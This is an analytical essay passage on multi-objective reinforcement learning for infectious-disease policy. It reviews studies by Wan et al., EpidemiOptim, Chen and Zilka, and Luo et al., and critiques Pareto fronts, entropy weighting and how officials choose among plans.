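Early in an outbreak, nobody knows how infectious the disease is or how well restrictions work. Wan, Zhang and Song (2020), in *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, therefore recalculate the options at every decision. Their model has three levels of restriction, each with its own infection rate. The software updates its estimates of these rates as case numbers arrive. The updates are Bayesian, so an initial estimate is weighted like a certain amount of earlier data.

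For example, suppose the initial estimate for one level counts as much as observing 100 infections in 500 days of exposure to an infectious person, a rate of 0.2 per day. If the authority then observes 60 infections in another 500 days, the new estimate is $160/1000=0.16$. The initial estimates came from SARS and from assumptions that the middle level cuts transmission by 80% and the strictest by 90%.

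The software then finds the best policy for each of several weights on economic loss. It simulates each policy many times and shows the expected infections and costs, a range of likely outcomes, and the action to take now under that policy. The policymaker picks a policy, and the software repeats the process at the next decision. In a demonstration for Beijing on 10 February 2020, three of the policies resembled suppression, mitigation and periodic lockdown.

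In simulations of six Chinese cities with weekly decisions, these policies generally achieved better trade-offs between infections and economic loss than simple rules. Policies based on thresholds for the number of infectious people did nearly as well as neural networks, which is useful because officials can read and explain a threshold. Among the simple rules for suppression, those that acted sooner had fewer infections and lower costs, so an authority choosing among them could act early without deciding how to weigh health against the economy.

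This method uses weighted sums, so it can miss plans like shielding. Wan and colleagues argue that a representative set of weights is enough, since the authority chooses among only a few actions at each decision. Their argument is reasonable with three levels of restriction, but less so when the actions include protecting particular groups.

Choosing again each week also makes the forecasts less reliable, because each forecast assumes that the authority will keep the same weight until the end. If a minister chooses a lenient policy in week three and a strict one in week six, the outcome forecast in week three won't happen. The early leniency may also have let the outbreak grow so much that the strict policy costs more than it would have at the start.

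### When the front depends on the learner

The toolbox *EpidemiOptim* lets users replace the disease model, the learning algorithm or the cost functions independently, so an economist can change the formula for lost output without changing the disease model. A web page with sliders lets non-experts change the balance between objectives, or set a maximum number of deaths or a maximum economic loss, and watch a simulated outbreak under the resulting policy.

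A new cost function doesn't always change the plans, though. The toolbox's example, a weekly decision on whether to lock down the Paris region, uses a model without age groups, so replacing deaths with years of life lost would change the cost's units but not the plans.

The example also shows that a learned front is only an approximation. The team compared several algorithms on two objectives, deaths and lost output over a year. Below 1,000 deaths, separate learners trained for about 20 weights found plans that cost around €20 billion less than an evolutionary algorithm's. Above 25,000 deaths, the evolutionary algorithm's plans were €10 billion to €15 billion cheaper. An official who saw only the evolutionary algorithm's front would overestimate the cost of keeping deaths very low. Merging the plans from all the algorithms and removing the dominated ones gives a better front.

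Plans in the middle of the front, with an average of between 1,000 and 50,000 deaths, usually led to either few or many deaths, depending on the outbreak. A plan with an expected 25,000 deaths is therefore closer to a gamble between a very good result and a very bad one than to the compromise an official may think it is. The authority rejected a lottery between policies, but a deterministic policy can still be a gamble when the outbreak is random. Showing the range of outcomes for each plan, as Wan and colleagues do, would make the gamble visible.

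Checking for domination can also reveal mistakes in recent work. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) trained a Pareto Conditioned Network on infections, deaths and economic impact over 50 days. The planner set the strength of closures, quarantine and vaccination from 0 to 10. It chose moderate, sustained measures when it balanced the objectives, and strong, early measures when infections had priority. When the economy had priority, it used no interventions, and the Pareto front shrank to this single plan.

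But the formula for economic impact includes only closures and quarantine, so vaccination is free. Vaccinating at full strength and doing nothing else would have the same economic impact as doing nothing, with fewer infections and deaths. It therefore dominates the do-nothing plan, which the study puts on the Pareto front. Chen and Zilka acknowledge that their economic costs are not calibrated to real ones, but this error doesn't depend on calibration. The network either failed to find a better plan or treated vaccination as if it had a cost.

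### Letting the data set the weights

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *H2-MARL*, try to avoid asking anyone for weights. Their planners restrict travel between townships in four Chinese cities, and the reward penalises strain on hospitals and lost mobility. The software calculates the two weights with the *entropy weight method*:

$$w_c=\frac{1-H_c}{2-H_c-H_r},\qquad w_r=\frac{1-H_r}{2-H_c-H_r}$$

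$H_c$ and $H_r$ measure how evenly normalised hospital strain and mobility loss are spread over the days. They range from 0, when the total falls on a single day, to 1, when it is spread equally across all days. An objective that varies more from day to day receives more weight.

Suppose the normalised values for mobility loss are the same on each of four days, while 70% of the total for hospital strain falls on one day and 10% on each of the others. Then $H_r=1$, and mobility loss gets a weight of zero, even if people are confined to their township on all four days. The method was designed to pick out the measures that best distinguish between options, which can be useful for summarising data. But how much a harm varies doesn't show how bad it is, and mobility data can't determine how many trips a hospital bed is worth.

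The designers' values still influenced the reward through the formulas for the two harms. Hospital strain grows as $e^{H/h_0}$, where $H$ is the number of patients and $h_0$ is a constant the designers choose. The table shows what happened in Guangzhou when they changed $h_0$.

| $h_0$ | Average patients in hospital | Share of normal travel allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | 42% |
| 72 | 18 | 63% |
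| 144 | 28 | 84% |

At 144, the planner also failed to reach the study's goal of almost no new cases. Doubling or halving one hand-picked number substantially changed the balance between hospitals and travel, even though the weights were supposed to come from the data.

To test the automatic weights, Luo and colleagues also trained planners without them. In Wuxi, Chongqing and Ezhou, the planners with automatic weights did better on both hospital strain and mobility loss. This doesn't show that the weights struck a better balance between the two harms, because a plan that is better on both scores higher under any positive weights, including equal ones. Training without automatic weights must therefore have missed a better plan for its own objective, unless the study's averages hide an effect of discounting. The automatic weights may have made learning easier. In Guangzhou, the planner without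 them had fewer hospital patients but allowed only half as much travel, so neither plan was better on both measures.

The study describes its result as Pareto optimal, but it offers each city only one plan and compares it with a few alternatives. In Wuxi, a simple threshold rule led to far fewer hospital patients than the study's plan (14 against 93) but allowed far less travel (21% against 56%). The study ranks its own plan higher because it scores plans by their distance from an ideal point, which gives the two normalised harms equal weight. A city that worried more about its hospitals could reasonably prefer the threshold rule.

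### Choosing from the front

A Pareto front lets officials postpone choosing weights, but someone has already chosen its axes, and that choice can remove good plans from the list. Suppose shielding old people prevented no infections and only shifted them to younger people. If the axes were infections and cost, doing nothing would dominate shielding, because it would lead to the same number of infections at a lower cost. The software would then discard shielding and officials would never see it, even though it would still save 15,000 years of life.

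Adding years of life lost as a third axis would bring shielding back. But each new axis makes it harder for one plan to dominate another, and the number of plans on the front can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Since nobody can carefully compare hundreds of plans, an analyst can group similar ones and show one from each group, or officials can first set limits, such as a maximum number of deaths. If officials tend to choose a middle option, whoever picks the extremes for a short list has a lot of influence over the result.

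The Belgian and Chinese studies tested their plans in simulations, without asking officials to choose among them. Bolshov and Chumachenko want researchers to test learned policies prospectively, and such a test could include how officials choose. For example, researchers could show two groups of officials the same five plans and add a very strict sixth plan for one group only. If that group chose stricter plans from the original five than the other group did, the extra plan would be affecting their decision.

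Choosing a plan after seeing the results also makes it easier to rationalise. A minister who already wants to reopen restaurants can look for a plan that does so and then claim that its balance of harms is right. But few people know in advance how many lost contacts they would accept to prevent one hospitalisation, and seeing the consequences may help them form a considered view. Officials could choose a plan by its expected outcomes before learning which measures it uses, and record their reasons so that others can judge whether those reasons support the choice.

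Choosing one plan over another also implies a price per death averted, which the authority can calculate. In two simulated outbreaks from the *EpidemiOptim* example, one plan led to 6,023 deaths and €59.5 billion in lost output, and another led to 41,216 deaths and €13.1 billion. Choosing the first over the second means giving up about €1.3 million in output for each death averted. An official who rejects that figure when setting a weight, but chooses the first plan from a chart, is being inconsistent and should reconsider one of the two answers. Wan and colleagues consider the choice among such plans arguably beyond data-driven methods, and suggest presenting the options to a committee or to citizens for discussion or a vote.
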